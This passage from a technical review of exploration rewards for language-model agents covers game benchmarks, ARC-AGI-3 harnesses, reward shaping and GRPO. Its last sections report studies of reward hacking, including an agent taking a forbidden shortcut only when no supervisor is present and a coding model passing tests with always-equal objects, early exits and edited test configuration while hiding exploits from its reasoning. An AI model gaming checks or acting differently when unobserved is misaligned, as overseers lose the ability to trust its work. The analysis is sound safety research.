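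From the chosen state, the agent makes three attempts of up to 50 steps. After each one, the model compares the attempts made so far with one another and with the five best. It picks two to four important situations and writes down which actions helped in each. If two attempts without the sword end at the troll and one with the sword gets past, the model might recommend taking the sword, even though picking it up earns no points. GLoW puts the lesson in the next prompt, whereas GRPO uses such comparisons to change the model's weights.

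Kim and Hwang argue that averaging over $m$ attempts divides the variance of such an estimate by $m$. Their proof assumes the attempts are independent, but GLoW gives each attempt the lessons from the previous one. The proof also treats the comparison, which is a written judgement, as a numerical average.

### GLoW against trained agents

Kim and Hwang tested GLoW on ten Jericho games with 1,000 steps per run, and report that it was comparable to trained agents that took 100 to 800 times as many. For GLoW, they give the best score in each run, averaged over three runs. The XTX scores in their comparison are averages over its last 100 training episodes. Tuyls and colleagues also published XTX's best scores, which are the fairer match:

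| Game | ReAct, best | Intelligent Go-Explore, best | GLoW, best | XTX, average | XTX, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 800,000 | 800,000 |
| *Zork1* | 48.3 | 44.3 | 73.0 | 103.4 | 152.7 |
| *Zork3* | 3.0 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| *Enchanter* | 46.7 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 52.0 | 66.7 |
| *Deephome* | 11.0 | 71.3 | 75.0 | 77.7 | 92.3 |
| *Ludicorp* | 19.7 | 28.3 | 73.7 | 78.8 | 91.0 |
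| *Balances* | 10.0 | 10.0 | 16.7 | 24.0 | 26.7 |
| *Pentari* | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 49.6 | 60.0 |
| *Detective* | 113.3 | 316.7 | 310.0 | 312.2 | 340.0 |

GLoW beats XTX's average on *Enchanter* and *Zork3*, but XTX's best score is higher on all eight games. Comparing GLoW with XTX's best score favours XTX, because XTX had far more attempts from which to take its best. GLoW's results are still impressive for 1,000 steps.

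Much of the reduction in steps comes from the language model itself. On *Zork1*, the plain ReAct agent reached 48.3 points in 1,000 steps, more than Intelligent Go-Explore. Kim and Hwang checked whether GPT-4.1-mini had memorized the games by asking it for routes between locations. It answered 10.9% of the *Zork1* questions correctly and fewer than 20% for every game. Memorized maps are therefore an unlikely explanation, but the test did not cover puzzles, such as how to get past the troll.

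The archive methods had another advantage over ReAct. ReAct played 20 separate episodes of 50 steps, so it could never get more than 50 commands from the start, while GLoW and Intelligent Go-Explore could explore for 50 steps beyond a saved state. This may explain some of the large difference on *Deephome*. The budget also appears to exclude replayed actions, since Kim and Hwang assign all 1,000 steps to exploration when they calculate how often GLoW returns to a state.

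Removing parts of GLoW gives better evidence for its design. Removing the comparison of attempts, the analysis and the five stored attempts together lowered the score from 73.0 to 51.3 on *Zork1* and from 73.7 to 22.0 on *Ludicorp*. Replacing only the comparison with a reflection on the latest attempt lowered the score to 54.7 on *Ludicorp* but only to 70.0 on *Zork1*. Results varied widely between runs, so it is uncertain how much each part contributes.

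More attempts per state did not always help. On *Ludicorp*, the agent scored 34.0 points with one attempt per state, 73.7 with three and 53.3 with five. With five attempts, the budget may allow only three returns to the archive, so the agent has fewer chances to leave an unpromising state.

### States that are lost or look alike

Intelligent Go-Explore restores a saved state, and GLoW repeats the actions that led to it. An agent on a live website often can't do either, because it cannot take back an order it has placed, and a user will remember a question it has already asked.

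Replaying actions also fails easily when outcomes are random. If each of 30 commands has a 2% chance of going differently, the whole sequence succeeds only about 55% of the time ($0.98^{30}$). Replay can also fail when hidden facts change between episodes: if the knife is in a different place in every new game, a replay may lead the agent to an empty drawer.

XTX learns how to return instead of replaying exact actions, and it can adapt when something unexpected happens. It still did worse when Tuyls and colleagues made the games random and added irrelevant sentences to the text. Its average score fell from 103.4 to 67.7 on *Zork1* and also fell on the other four games in this test.

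Even perfect restoration cannot help if the program misidentifies the state. Suppose an agent puts a dirty knife on the countertop and the program records that this did not finish the task. The agent picks up the knife, washes it and comes back. If the countertop text is the same as before, a program that identifies states by their latest text will mark "put the knife on the countertop" as already tried, and the agent would avoid the one action that completes the task.

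Adding more information to each state can separate some of these cases. Tuyls and colleagues add the results of "look" and "inventory" to every observation, and GLoW's archive also lists the inventory. An inventory that lists only "knife" would not distinguish a clean knife from a dirty one. Including the full history would distinguish them, but it would also make almost every state unique, so the program could no longer recognize a return to the same place.

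### Surprise as a reason to look something up

An agent that cannot go back can still use surprise to decide when it needs help. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents*, do this for agents that operate smartphone apps. Before an action, the model predicts a description of the next screen. Afterwards, it describes the screen it actually sees. The program compares the word probabilities in the prediction, $P$, and the later description, $Q$:

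$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_w P(w)\log_2\frac{P(w)}{M(w)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_w Q(w)\log_2\frac{Q(w)}{M(w)}, \qquad M = \frac{P+Q}{2}$$

The result is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if they have no words in common. The program adds a correction for probability spread over unlikely words, then totals the scores for each app. If an app's total is above a threshold, the program searches manuals, source code and past episodes, and puts a short guide to the app in the agent's prompt.

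With these guides, GPT-5 completed 103 of 116 tasks in the AndroidWorld benchmark, up from 98, and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 83, up from 76. Grok 4 Fast fell from 71 to 70, and from 10 to 6 on the 19 hardest tasks. Li and colleagues did not test giving the agent the guides regardless of surprise, so the gains may come from the guides alone.

### Trying every action in an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small, turn-based games that come without instructions. An agent has to find out what its actions do and what counts as winning. In the preview version, which had six games, the only feedback was that the agent had completed a level or had to restart it. Most levels show the whole playing area, so the hidden parts are mainly the rules and the goal.

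Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025), in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, explored the preview games with a program that uses neither a language model nor training. It builds a map of the screens it has seen and the actions that connect them:

1. It divides the screen into patches of a single colour and ranks them by how much they look like buttons or objects.
2. If the current screen has an untried action of high enough rank, it tries one at random.
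3. Otherwise, it takes the shortest known path to a screen that has one.
4. If no such screen is within reach, it also allows actions of lower rank.

The program also hides the status bar, because its count of remaining steps would make the same position look new after every move.

With 4,000 steps per game, the program completed 10 levels across the three private games. An agent that acted at random completed 6, and one that used GPT-4.1 to write code completed 5. Using the map to plan routes helped. In one game, a version that preferred untried actions but did not plan routes to them completed 4 levels, while the full program completed 7.

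In longer runs of up to eight hours, the program completed a median of 30 of the 52 levels across all six games. A bug limited it to 12 private levels in the official evaluation, compared with a median of 16 in later runs. The submitted version did not mark actions as tried if they reset the game, so it could keep choosing such an action as the nearest "untried" one and resetting the game.

Systematic search takes more steps as the number of possible screens grows, and one level took a median of about 69,000. Rudakov and colleagues also say their method would fail if outcomes were random or the agent could observe only part of the environment.

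### What current models achieve

The Decoder reported that every frontier model scored below 1% when the full ARC-AGI-3 benchmark came out in March 2026. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave verified results for GPT-6 Astra on non-public games. ARC Prize tested the model with two harnesses, the software that controls what input a model receives and what it retains between requests. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

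| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Comparisons with other models should use the standard score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The older model also improves with better memory. According to The Decoder, OpenAI says it reaches 38.3% with similar settings.

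Astra's weights were the same in both tests, so the gap of 36 to 81 points must come from the harness. This is strong evidence that what an agent retains can matter as much as how hard it reasons. The standard harness also lets the model keep notes, so the tests do not compare memory with no memory. The Provider Adapter changes two things at once, and ARC Prize does not report their separate effects. With no reasoning effort, there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve, so the 96.7% score at that setting suggests that the record of the conversation may matter more.

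It is also unclear how much of the gap comes from better exploration. An agent that discovers a rule and then forgets it can fail in the same way as one that never discovered it. Memory also helps with planning, and the score depends on both whether the agent finishes and how many actions it uses. Neither harness is described as counting visits, restoring old states or listing untried actions, so the results provide little evidence about whether novelty helped.

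Astra's notes suggest that it relied on working out the rules. It recorded which screen positions controlled which mechanisms, where objects were, and its planned sequence of moves. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. The graph-based program instead made progress by trying many actions.

A harness can also contain knowledge that helps with only one game. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. This is less of a problem for the Provider Adapter, which uses general features for managing long conversations. TNW reports that an Nvidia harness let Claude Opus 5 complete every level, but ARC Prize does not normally verify outside submissions for ARC-AGI-3, according to its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*.

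ARC Prize notes that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals. The games therefore don't test whether the same kind of memory would help an agent on a website that changes between visits. Researchers could test whether memory improves exploration itself by counting how often an agent with each harness repeats an action whose result it has already seen in the same state.

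## How can an agent collect exploration reward without making progress?

An exploration reward depends on something a program can measure, such as an unfamiliar observation, a surprising sentence or a rise in belief. An agent can often produce these without getting closer to finishing its task, and training then reinforces the behavior. Researchers have documented several forms of this in small neural-network agents. There is less evidence for language models, and some of the best-known failures have been predicted but not yet demonstrated.

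### Watching unpredictable noise

Some bonuses reward the agent when its model of the environment predicts the next observation badly. Prediction errors usually shrink with experience, so the bonus should lead the agent to unfamiliar places. But Caron and colleagues point out that the errors persist where outcomes are random, so the agent keeps earning the bonus in places it already understands. The standard example is an agent that stops in front of a television that changes channels at random. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) credits this noisy-television problem to *Exploration by random network distillation* (Burda and colleagues, 2018).

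Suppose a web page shows one of ten adverts at random each time it loads. Even a model that has learned these odds perfectly gives each advert a probability of 1/10. If the bonus is the negative log-probability of the observation, the agent earns $\log 10 \approx 2.30$ for every reload, however long it has been training. It earns nothing for opening a drawer whose contents the model predicts with certainty.

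The opposite reward, which pays agents for accurate predictions, can also fail. Lidayan and colleagues describe agents that earn it by staring at a blank wall. They explain that this reward treats unpredictable situations as less valuable, which suits a dangerous environment but discourages exploration in a safe one. They explain the noisy television by the fact that information can be worthless. They define the value of information as the extra reward that a perfect learner could expect because of what it has observed so far. For example, an agent trying to put a clean knife on a countertop gets no useful information from a thousand adverts, even though they contain plenty of information.

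These cases come from agents in simulated worlds. The language-model experiments discussed so far include no reports of an agent reloading a page to see its text change, perhaps because few of them use prediction error as a training reward. But such a case is easy to construct, as the example of a page with a clock showed for the duplicate-observation penalty.

### Writing odd text to seem novel

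A model with a perplexity bonus, such as the one in CDE, gets a larger reward for text to which it assigns low probability. Yang and colleagues warn that such a model could raise its bonus by writing incoherently, but they present this as a risk, not as something they observed. The closest evidence from language-model training is that MERCI's accuracy dropped when the researchers removed its filter for repetition and other unhelpful text. This drop would be expected if the model had learned to produce such text, but it doesn't prove that it had.

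An agent can raise its exploration bonus by padding its solutions with random tokens, even if only correct answers receive the bonus. Suppose a correct solution has 100 tokens with an average surprise of 0.3 nats, and the model adds ten random tokens with a surprise of 10 nats each. The average almost quadruples, to $130/110 \approx 1.18$ nats. If the checker reads only the final answer, the padded solution still passes. Capping the bonus limits how much padding can increase it. ExTra measures novelty with embeddings instead of surprise, but adding an irrelevant paragraph might change the embedding too.

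### Collecting the same reward again

Suppose a designer adds 0.1 to the reward each time the agent picks up the knife. An agent with 48 steps left can earn 2.4 by picking it up and putting it down 24 times, which is more than the 1.1 it would earn by finishing the task.

Motif's agent, a small neural network, fell into similar loops when repeated messages kept their full value.

Lidayan and colleagues found a clear example in Mountain Car, a standard test in which a car must rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb out of a valley. The task reward is −1 per step, and an episode ends at the goal or after 200 steps. The researchers added a reward for the car's distance from the bottom of the valley, which is sensible to reward because the car has to climb the opposite slope first. Early in training, the car got further up the slopes. It then learned to avoid the goal, because reaching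 it would have ended the episode and stopped the extra reward.

In another of their tests, only one of 100 levers gave a reward. Agents with a bonus for varied behaviour found the right lever but kept switching between it and useless ones.

Most published methods for language-model agents have a built-in defence against repetition. AREW divides a fixed amount of credit among the informative questions, and RePro rewards only changes in estimated progress. Their results therefore show little about how readily a language model would learn to repeat a sub-goal without such a defence.

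### The loophole in clipped belief rewards

ΔBelief-RL rewards a rise in the agent's belief in the secret word and clips a fall to zero, so in theory an agent can collect extra reward by letting its belief fall and rise again. Suppose the belief goes from 0.01 to 0.02, back to 0.01 and up to 0.02 again. The changes in log belief are 0.69, −0.69 and 0.69, which add up to 0.69 without clipping. With clipping, the total doubles to 1.39.

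The turn penalty outweighs the reward from small swings in belief. One fall and one rise take two turns, each with a penalty of 0.05. With the published weight of 0.1, a rise by a factor of $k$ earns $0.1 \log k$, so the cycle increases total reward only if $k$ is greater than $e$, or about 2.7. Doubling the belief loses 0.03 per cycle, while a tenfold rise gains 0.13. Games end after 20 turns, so an agent can complete at most ten cycles. Ten tenfold rises would earn 1.3 after the turn penalties, less than the 2 points for a win, but ten hundredfold rises would earn 3.6.

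The penalty of 1 for a repeated question is about 22,000 times the reward for a rise, so it also rules out the simplest way to waver. A reworded question might avoid the penalty, because another language model decides what counts as a repeat.

How the method assigns credit may matter more than any of these penalties. Auzina and colleagues compare each turn's reward with the rewards for the same turn in other games, without adding the belief rewards from later turns. A question that lowers the belief therefore gets no credit for the rise that follows. The rewards do total 1.39, but training does not maximize that total. A method that clipped falls and also passed later rewards back to earlier turns would be more vulnerable to an agent that lowers the belief to collect reward for raising it again.

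Nobody appears to have observed an agent wavering for reward. Auzina and colleagues found that their agents learned to ask fewer questions and repeat themselves less, which is the opposite of wavering. They also found that the per-turn penalty, added mainly to shorten games, stabilized training more than the other auxiliary terms did.

An agent's belief in the right answer can still fall and recover without any attempt to exploit the reward. In one published game transcript, the secret word is "honeycrisp". The simulated answerer confirms that the word is a fruit such as an apple, but later answers "No" when the agent asks about red apples, although Honeycrisp apples are mostly red. A model that trusts this answer should lower its belief in the right word. Clipping removes the penalty for that drop, so the agent then earns reward for returning to its earlier belief. Researchers could measure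 how often this happens by comparing the sum of the clipped rewards in each game with the net change in belief.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell described a general remedy in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\phi(s)$, its potential, which is higher for more promising states. The extra reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

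$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\phi(s') - \phi(s)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor: a reward that arrives one step later counts $\gamma$ times as much. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\phi(s_T) - \phi(s_0)$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. The agent can't influence $\phi(s_0)$. If the task never ends, $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, the term with the last potential shrinks to zero, so the same policies are best with and without the extra reward.

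Language-model training rarely meets those conditions. Yang and colleagues note that episodes are finite and that $\gamma$ is usually 1, so the final potential is not discounted. To keep the guarantee, the designer must give every ending the same potential, usually 0, whether the agent succeeded, gave up or ran out of steps.

In the knife game, suppose the potential is 0.3 while the agent holds a dirty knife, 0.6 once the knife is clean, and 0 otherwise. For comparison, a plain bonus gives 0.3 for every pick-up and every wash. Success at the task earns 1:

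| Attempt | Plain bonus | Shaping, final potential kept | Shaping, final potential set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes the task | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Washes the knife, then runs out of steps | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Picks up the dirty knife and puts it back ten times | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |

Both kinds of shaping remove any gain from repeated pick-ups, but only the version in the last column gives every attempt the same total as the outcome reward.

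The guarantee covers which policies are best, not how quickly an agent finds one. When Lidayan and colleagues used the car's distance from the valley floor as a potential, the agent no longer gained by avoiding the goal, but it also learned no faster than it did without the added reward. They suspect this was because each time the car rolled back, it lost the reward it had gained by climbing.

### Potentials that depend on a history or belief

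In a partially observed environment, a useful potential often has to depend on what the agent has seen. The cancellation still works, because it only requires a fixed number for each point in an episode, and that number can depend on a belief or a whole transcript. Lidayan and colleagues cite 2016 work by Eck and colleagues that defined potentials over beliefs for planning in POMDPs.

Information gain fits this form. If $\gamma$ is 1 and the potential is the negative entropy of the belief, the extra reward for a step equals the drop in entropy. The total therefore depends on how certain the agent is at the end. When searching three drawers and three cabinets for the knife, an agent that finds it and then does nothing keeps an extra reward of 1.66. Restoring the guarantee would require subtracting this amount when the episode ends.

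Lidayan and colleagues object to an earlier method that cancels the extra rewards at the end of an episode. They argue that what an agent learned keeps some of its value after the episode ends. This argument is good for facts about how the environment works but weaker for the knife's location, which changes in the next game.

The potential also has to stay fixed while training compares different policies. CIGPO meets this requirement because it computes the potential with a frozen model. IGPO computes it from the agent's own probabilities, so the potential changes with each weight update.

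Lidayan and colleagues prove their results for Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes, in which the agent starts without knowing the rules of its environment and its state includes everything it has observed so far. They show that potential-based rewards over these observation histories never change which way of learning is best. They also prove that any extra reward without this form changes the best behaviour in at least one environment.

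One of their experiments resembles an agent that adapts within its context. A small network had ten pulls on two levers, which paid out with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9, and had to find out which was better. The researchers rewarded it for pulling whichever lever had paid out first. With this plain reward, the network learned to stay with the worse lever whenever that lever paid out first. When the researchers instead used the count of these pulls as a potential, the network learned faster than it did with no added reward and still reached the best strategy.

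A second theorem covers the potential left over when an ordinary training episode ends. If the potential depends on the whole training history, never falls and has an upper limit, the amount an agent can gain from it in one episode eventually becomes negligible, because the potential can rise noticeably only a limited number of times. In Mountain Car, one such potential is a record of the furthest distance the car has ever reached. A smoothed version of that record helped the agent reach the goal sooner without teaching it to avoid the goal.

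The theorem does not cover a count that resets each episode, because the agent can earn the full reward again every time. Yet Yuan and colleagues found that their episodic bonus helped far more than the lifetime one. The reset made it useful in unfamiliar games by giving the agent a fresh reward for searching in each episode.

Lidayan and colleagues use the same approach to propose a repair for the noisy television problem. They split curiosity into two potentials. One is the error of a fixed prediction model in the agent's current state, so the agent gains reward when it reaches the television and loses that reward when it leaves. The other is the best accuracy the agent's learned model has reached so far on a fixed set of examples. Watching random channels can't keep raising that accuracy. The designer may refresh the fixed model and the examples only between episodes.

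### Does the guarantee survive GRPO?

The original guarantee applies to the expected sum of rewards, but GRPO trains on scores relative to a group. Whether the guarantee still holds depends on how the program assigns those scores.

Shaping has no effect in GRPO if each attempt gets one score, every ending has potential 0, and $\gamma$ is 1. All the attempts in a group start from the same state, so shaping subtracts the same $\phi(s_0)$ from each total, and GRPO removes this constant when it subtracts the mean. The guarantee holds, but a group in which every attempt fails still provides no signal.

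Giving each step credit for all later rewards doesn't solve this either. From step $t$ onwards, the extra rewards add up to $-\phi(s_t)$, which the agent's next action can't change. Shaping can still help a method such as PPO, whose critic may learn the value of holding a clean knife before the agent has finished the task.

Keeping the final potential gives a training signal in GRPO groups where every attempt fails. An attempt that washed the knife then scores higher than one that never found it. But this gives up the guarantee that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged. And when the attempts' rewards are otherwise equal, GRPO's normalization turns even a tiny difference in potential into a full-sized advantage.

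Comparing rewards turn by turn prevents the advantages from cancelling, even when the rewards do. Suppose that in a group of eight, one attempt picks up the knife on turn 3 and gets an extra 0.3 while the others get 0, so its advantage for that turn is 2.65. On turn 4, that attempt and three others each put a knife back and lose 0.3, which gives each of them an advantage of −1. The first attempt's two rewards cancel, but its two advantages add up to 1.65 because GRPO divides the rewards by a different standard deviation on each turn.

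Hu and colleagues give a related reason for adding ExTra's novelty bonus only after normalization. A bonus added to the group's scores before normalization can shrink or distort the task reward. For example, if one attempt in a group of eight succeeds and three of the failures earn a novelty bonus of 0.5 before normalization, the success's advantage drops from 2.65 to 1.98, and the advantage of each of those three failures rises from −0.38 to 0.54, so training reinforces them.

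### Progressive point matching

Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, keep the final potential on purpose and still claim the same best policies as under outcome reward. Their method breaks a reference solution into $n$ points, ending with the goal. The potential $\phi(s)$ is the number of points the attempt has reached, and the reward for a segment of text is the increase in this number, so reaching the same point again earns nothing.

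Without a further rule, a failed attempt that reached nine of ten points would score more than one that solved the problem by another route and reached only three. Fu and colleagues therefore count a point as reached once the attempt has reached everything that depends on it. Reaching the goal makes every earlier point count, so any successful attempt scores the full $n$.

Their proof assumes that some policy always reaches the goal and so earns $n$, the maximum, every time. Without this assumption, the claim can fail. Suppose that with ten points, the best available policy succeeds half the time and otherwise reaches no points, for an average of 5. Another policy always reaches nine points but never succeeds, for an average of 9. Point matching then favours the second policy, even though outcome reward favours the first.

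Partially observed tasks often lack a policy that always succeeds, because the object may be in the last place the agent has time to look or a user may stop replying. Fu and colleagues also assume that the agent sees the full state and never loses progress. They tested the method on arithmetic, matrix and mathematics problems rather than on hidden environments. In one test, a model with 1.7 billion parameters solved synthetic problems that needed longer and longer chains of reasoning:

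| Training signal | Length 8 | Length 16 | Length 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Point matching, one score per attempt | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Point matching, a score for each segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

The advantage of point matching appears on the longer problems, where few attempts succeed. On real competition problems, it was more accurate than GRPO on HMMT 2025 (37.9% vs. 35.4%) but less accurate on AIME 2025 (53.5% vs. 56.0%). In the tests without exact checks for each point, a Gemini model judged which points an attempt had reached, so the reward was only as reliable as that model's judgments.

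This work also documents a failure in language-model training. On a set of very hard problems, a model trained with a limit of 8,000 tokens began to guess answers early and stop reasoning. A model trained with 4,000 tokens did better when both later had 16,000. Fu and colleagues suspect that the first model could sometimes finish within its limit and learned to hurry, while the second never could and learned only from intermediate points. The early guesses were probably attempts to collect the reward for finishing, so they are not a clear case of an agent accumulating partial credit. They do show that training can miss the best policy even when there is a proof about what that policy does.

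### Comparing the defences

Most practical defences offer less than potential-based shaping in theory, though several provide a stronger training signal:

| Defence | What it guarantees | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Potential-based shaping, same potential at every ending | the same best policies as the task reward | no faster learning, and no effect on GRPO with one score per attempt |
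| Cap on the bonus | a limit on how much the bonus can add | odd text in correct answers, up to the cap |
| Bonus that decays to zero | training on the task reward alone at the end | habits that the agent learned earlier |
| Penalty for repeats, no positive bonus | no failed attempt earns more than 0 | a preference for less reliable plans with fewer repeats |
| Novelty only on success | no bonus for failed attempts | no help before the first success, and a preference for unusual but less reliable solutions |
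| Progressive point matching | the same best policies as outcome reward, if some policy always succeeds | partial progress that outweighs success when no policy always succeeds |

The duplicate-observation penalty never adds reward, but it can change which plan scores highest. With a penalty of 1/40 per repeat, a plan that succeeds 90% of the time and averages ten repeats scores $0.9 - 0.25 = 0.65$, while a plan that succeeds 70% of the time without repeats scores 0.70. The more reliable plan may have repeats because the agent goes back to check its work.

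Giving a novelty bonus only for successes has a similar flaw, because it can favor a less reliable method. A familiar method that always works earns 1, while an unusual method that works 80% of the time and earns a bonus of 0.4 when it does averages $0.8 \times 1.4 = 1.12$. ExTra adds its bonus to the advantage rather than to the reward, so this calculation does not apply to it exactly, but its accuracy fell below that of ordinary GRPO when the bonus was multiplied by five.

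Gradually reducing the bonus's weight always reduces its influence if the program adds the bonus after GRPO's normalization. If the program adds it before, normalization cancels out the change in weight in groups where every attempt fails, so the bonus keeps its full influence on the hardest tasks until the weight is exactly zero.

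## How do agents exploit measures of completion when part of the task is hidden?

The task reward can have loopholes, just as an exploration bonus can. It usually comes from a proxy measure, such as a test or a grader's verdict, that stands in for what the designer wants. If nobody has told the agent what the designer wants, it may follow the measure because it knows of no other goal. An agent that does know the goal can still score well without reaching it if the tests or the grader miss part of its work.

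### Gridworlds with a hidden score

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of nine small test environments from 2017, into text games. In five of them, the program keeps two scores. The observed reward is the one available for training, and the hidden reward measures what the designer actually wanted:

| Game | What the designer wants | How the observed reward goes wrong |
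|---|---|---|
| Boat Race | laps around a track | it pays for entering arrow tiles in the right direction, even the same tile again and again |
| Tomato Watering | watered plants | it counts plants that look watered, and a bucket makes them all look watered |
| Absent Supervisor | the same safe route every time | it penalizes a forbidden shortcut only when a supervisor is present |

The agent sees the whole grid as text, with one character per cell. The prompt lists its four moves and its recent observations and actions, but does not explain the other characters or state the goal. The researchers left this information out on purpose, because a model may have read about the games and because a designer can rarely list everything that counts as unsafe. The agent can see most of the game's state, and the main thing hidden from it is the objective.

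In one Boat Race episode, GPT-5-mini began stepping back and forth between two cells after step 36 and never completed a lap. It continued even after writing in its reasoning that it had been oscillating. In Tomato Watering, GPT-5-mini averaged an observed reward of 13.26 and a hidden reward of 3.41, while Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both.

Çağatan and Zhao call this specification gaming, but it is weak evidence that the models preferred reward to the goal. The prompts printed in the paper don't show the agent its reward, so an untrained model has little basis for pursuing it. Going back and forth also earned relatively little reward. GPT-5-mini's average observed reward in Boat Race was 9.43, compared with 24.07 for Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which completed laps.

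In another game, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a misleadingly high score on a test of whether an agent allows itself to be switched off. The transcripts showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an item to collect. The researchers rightly call this safety accidental. A model that walks onto the bucket tile without knowing what the tile does may likewise be unsafe by accident.

Çağatan and Zhao tested whether the agents failed because they weren't told the goal. When they told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps in Boat Race, its hidden reward rose from −9.06 to 21.96. Qwen3-235B-Thinking reached 48.42 without being told, and they conclude that an unclear task is not the main problem. But stating the goal closed more than half of the gap between the two models, and the rest may reflect a difference in ability. Without the goal, Qwen3-235B-Instruct's observed reward was −19.94, so it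 was not exploiting the measure successfully.

### Does early competence stop exploration?

The researchers then trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the observed reward, using GRPO. For the two larger models, the scores in the games with a hidden reward changed as follows:

| Game and model | Observed, before | Observed, after | Hidden, before | Hidden, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
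| Absent Supervisor, 7B | −50.0 | about 25 | −56.0 | about 10 |
| Absent Supervisor, 14B | −62.5 | about 40 | −62.5 | about 25 |
| Boat Race, 7B | −24.2 | about 22 | −23.1 | about 0 |
| Boat Race, 14B | −35.2 | about 22 | −28.7 | about 0 |

The first row leaves out one of three training runs, which stalled, and the 14B runs stopped before fully converging. Training opened a gap between the two rewards in every row, though the untrained models scored so badly on both that there was little room for a gap beforehand. The hidden reward also rose in every row, by between 23 and 88 points. These figures do not fit the claim in the paper's introduction that training "fails to improve, and can degrade" hidden performance.

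Çağatan and Zhao explain the gap as a failure of exploration. The model is competent enough to find a rewarding strategy at once, GRPO reinforces it, and the agent never tries the safe alternative. They tried several remedies:

- GiGPO, which compares individual actions as well as whole attempts, led to the same behaviour.
- A prompt that told the agent to consider unexplored areas and question the obvious move delayed the shortcut in Absent Supervisor but did not prevent it.
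- A history of ten steps instead of two made no difference.
- A small bonus for entropy, which rewards less predictable word choices, had no effect on the exploits, and one ten times as large made the output incoherent.

One would expect these results if exploration were not the problem. In Absent Supervisor, the shortcut earns more observed reward than the safe route whenever the supervisor is away, so an agent that had tried both routes a thousand times would still learn to take the shortcut.

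Boat Race is similar. The agents that went back and forth ended with an observed reward of about 22, and the untrained model that completed laps earned 24.07. The researchers estimate a maximum observed reward of about 50, but that model's hidden reward was already close to its own maximum, so laps probably earn about 24. If so, an agent that discovered laps would have had almost no reason to prefer them.

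Their explanation does fit Island Navigation, a game in which the observed reward matches what the designer wants. The smaller models learned to walk into the water. They seem to have treated the water as the goal, since both end the episode, and ending it quickly avoids the penalty for further steps. The real goal gives a far larger reward, so reaching it even a few times could have changed what the agent learned. One of the 14B training runs found the goal and reached a nearly perfect score.

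### Learning to predict the evaluator

An agent can learn what a measure rewards even if nobody describes the measure to it. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, studied this in models that write programs. The main model had 14 billion parameters and received only the problem statement. GRPO training rewarded it for the share of tests its programs passed. The tests were incomplete and had three loopholes. A program could return an object that compares as equal to any answer, exit before the tests finished, or alter the test configuration. A complete set of tests, not used in training, measured whether the programs worked.

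The score on the complete tests rose to 49% over the first hundred steps of training, then fell to 12% while the score on the incomplete tests climbed to 86%. By the end, about 65% of the submitted programs were hacks, meaning that they scored at least 80% on the incomplete tests and less than 10% on the complete ones.

During training, the researchers repeatedly showed the model a fixed set of problems with finished solutions and asked three questions about each. Does the solution solve the problem? Would a limited evaluator accept it? Is there a way it could pass despite being wrong? Two other models rated how well it answered. Its abilities passed a fixed threshold in this order:

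| What the model does | Training step |
|---|---|
| judges whether a solution is correct | 27 |
| predicts whether the tests would accept it | 47 |
| explains how a wrong solution could pass | 103 |
| hacks in at least a quarter of its attempts, at two checks in a row | 164 |

Beigi and colleagues conclude that understanding the evaluator comes before hacking, or more exactly, before frequent hacking. In one series of answers they published, the model already uses the object that equals everything at step 40 and presents this as a proper solution. At step 80 it expresses doubt, and at step 140 it writes that the program does not solve the problem but that the tests will accept it. This order suggests that the model may first find a hack by chance, get rewarded for it, and only later work out why it worked.

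The model's answers also predicted how often it would hack later in training. Some versions hacked in under 5% of attempts but often answered all three questions well, and twenty training steps later they hacked in 37%. Versions that began at 15% to 30% but answered poorly hacked in only 25% after the same number of steps. About a third of the exploits the model could explain when asked did not appear in its ordinary reasoning, so someone reading only that reasoning would have missed them.

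The questions mention a limited evaluator and a possible mismatch, so they measure whether the model can explain a loophole, not whether it thinks of one unprompted. Removing the related patterns from the model's internal activations gives stronger evidence that the knowledge matters. This lowered the hacking rate by 26 percentage points and barely affected coding ability without an evaluator (61% to 59%). It also reduced partly correct solutions and increased ordinary failures, so Beigi and colleagues don't present it as a remedy without side effects.

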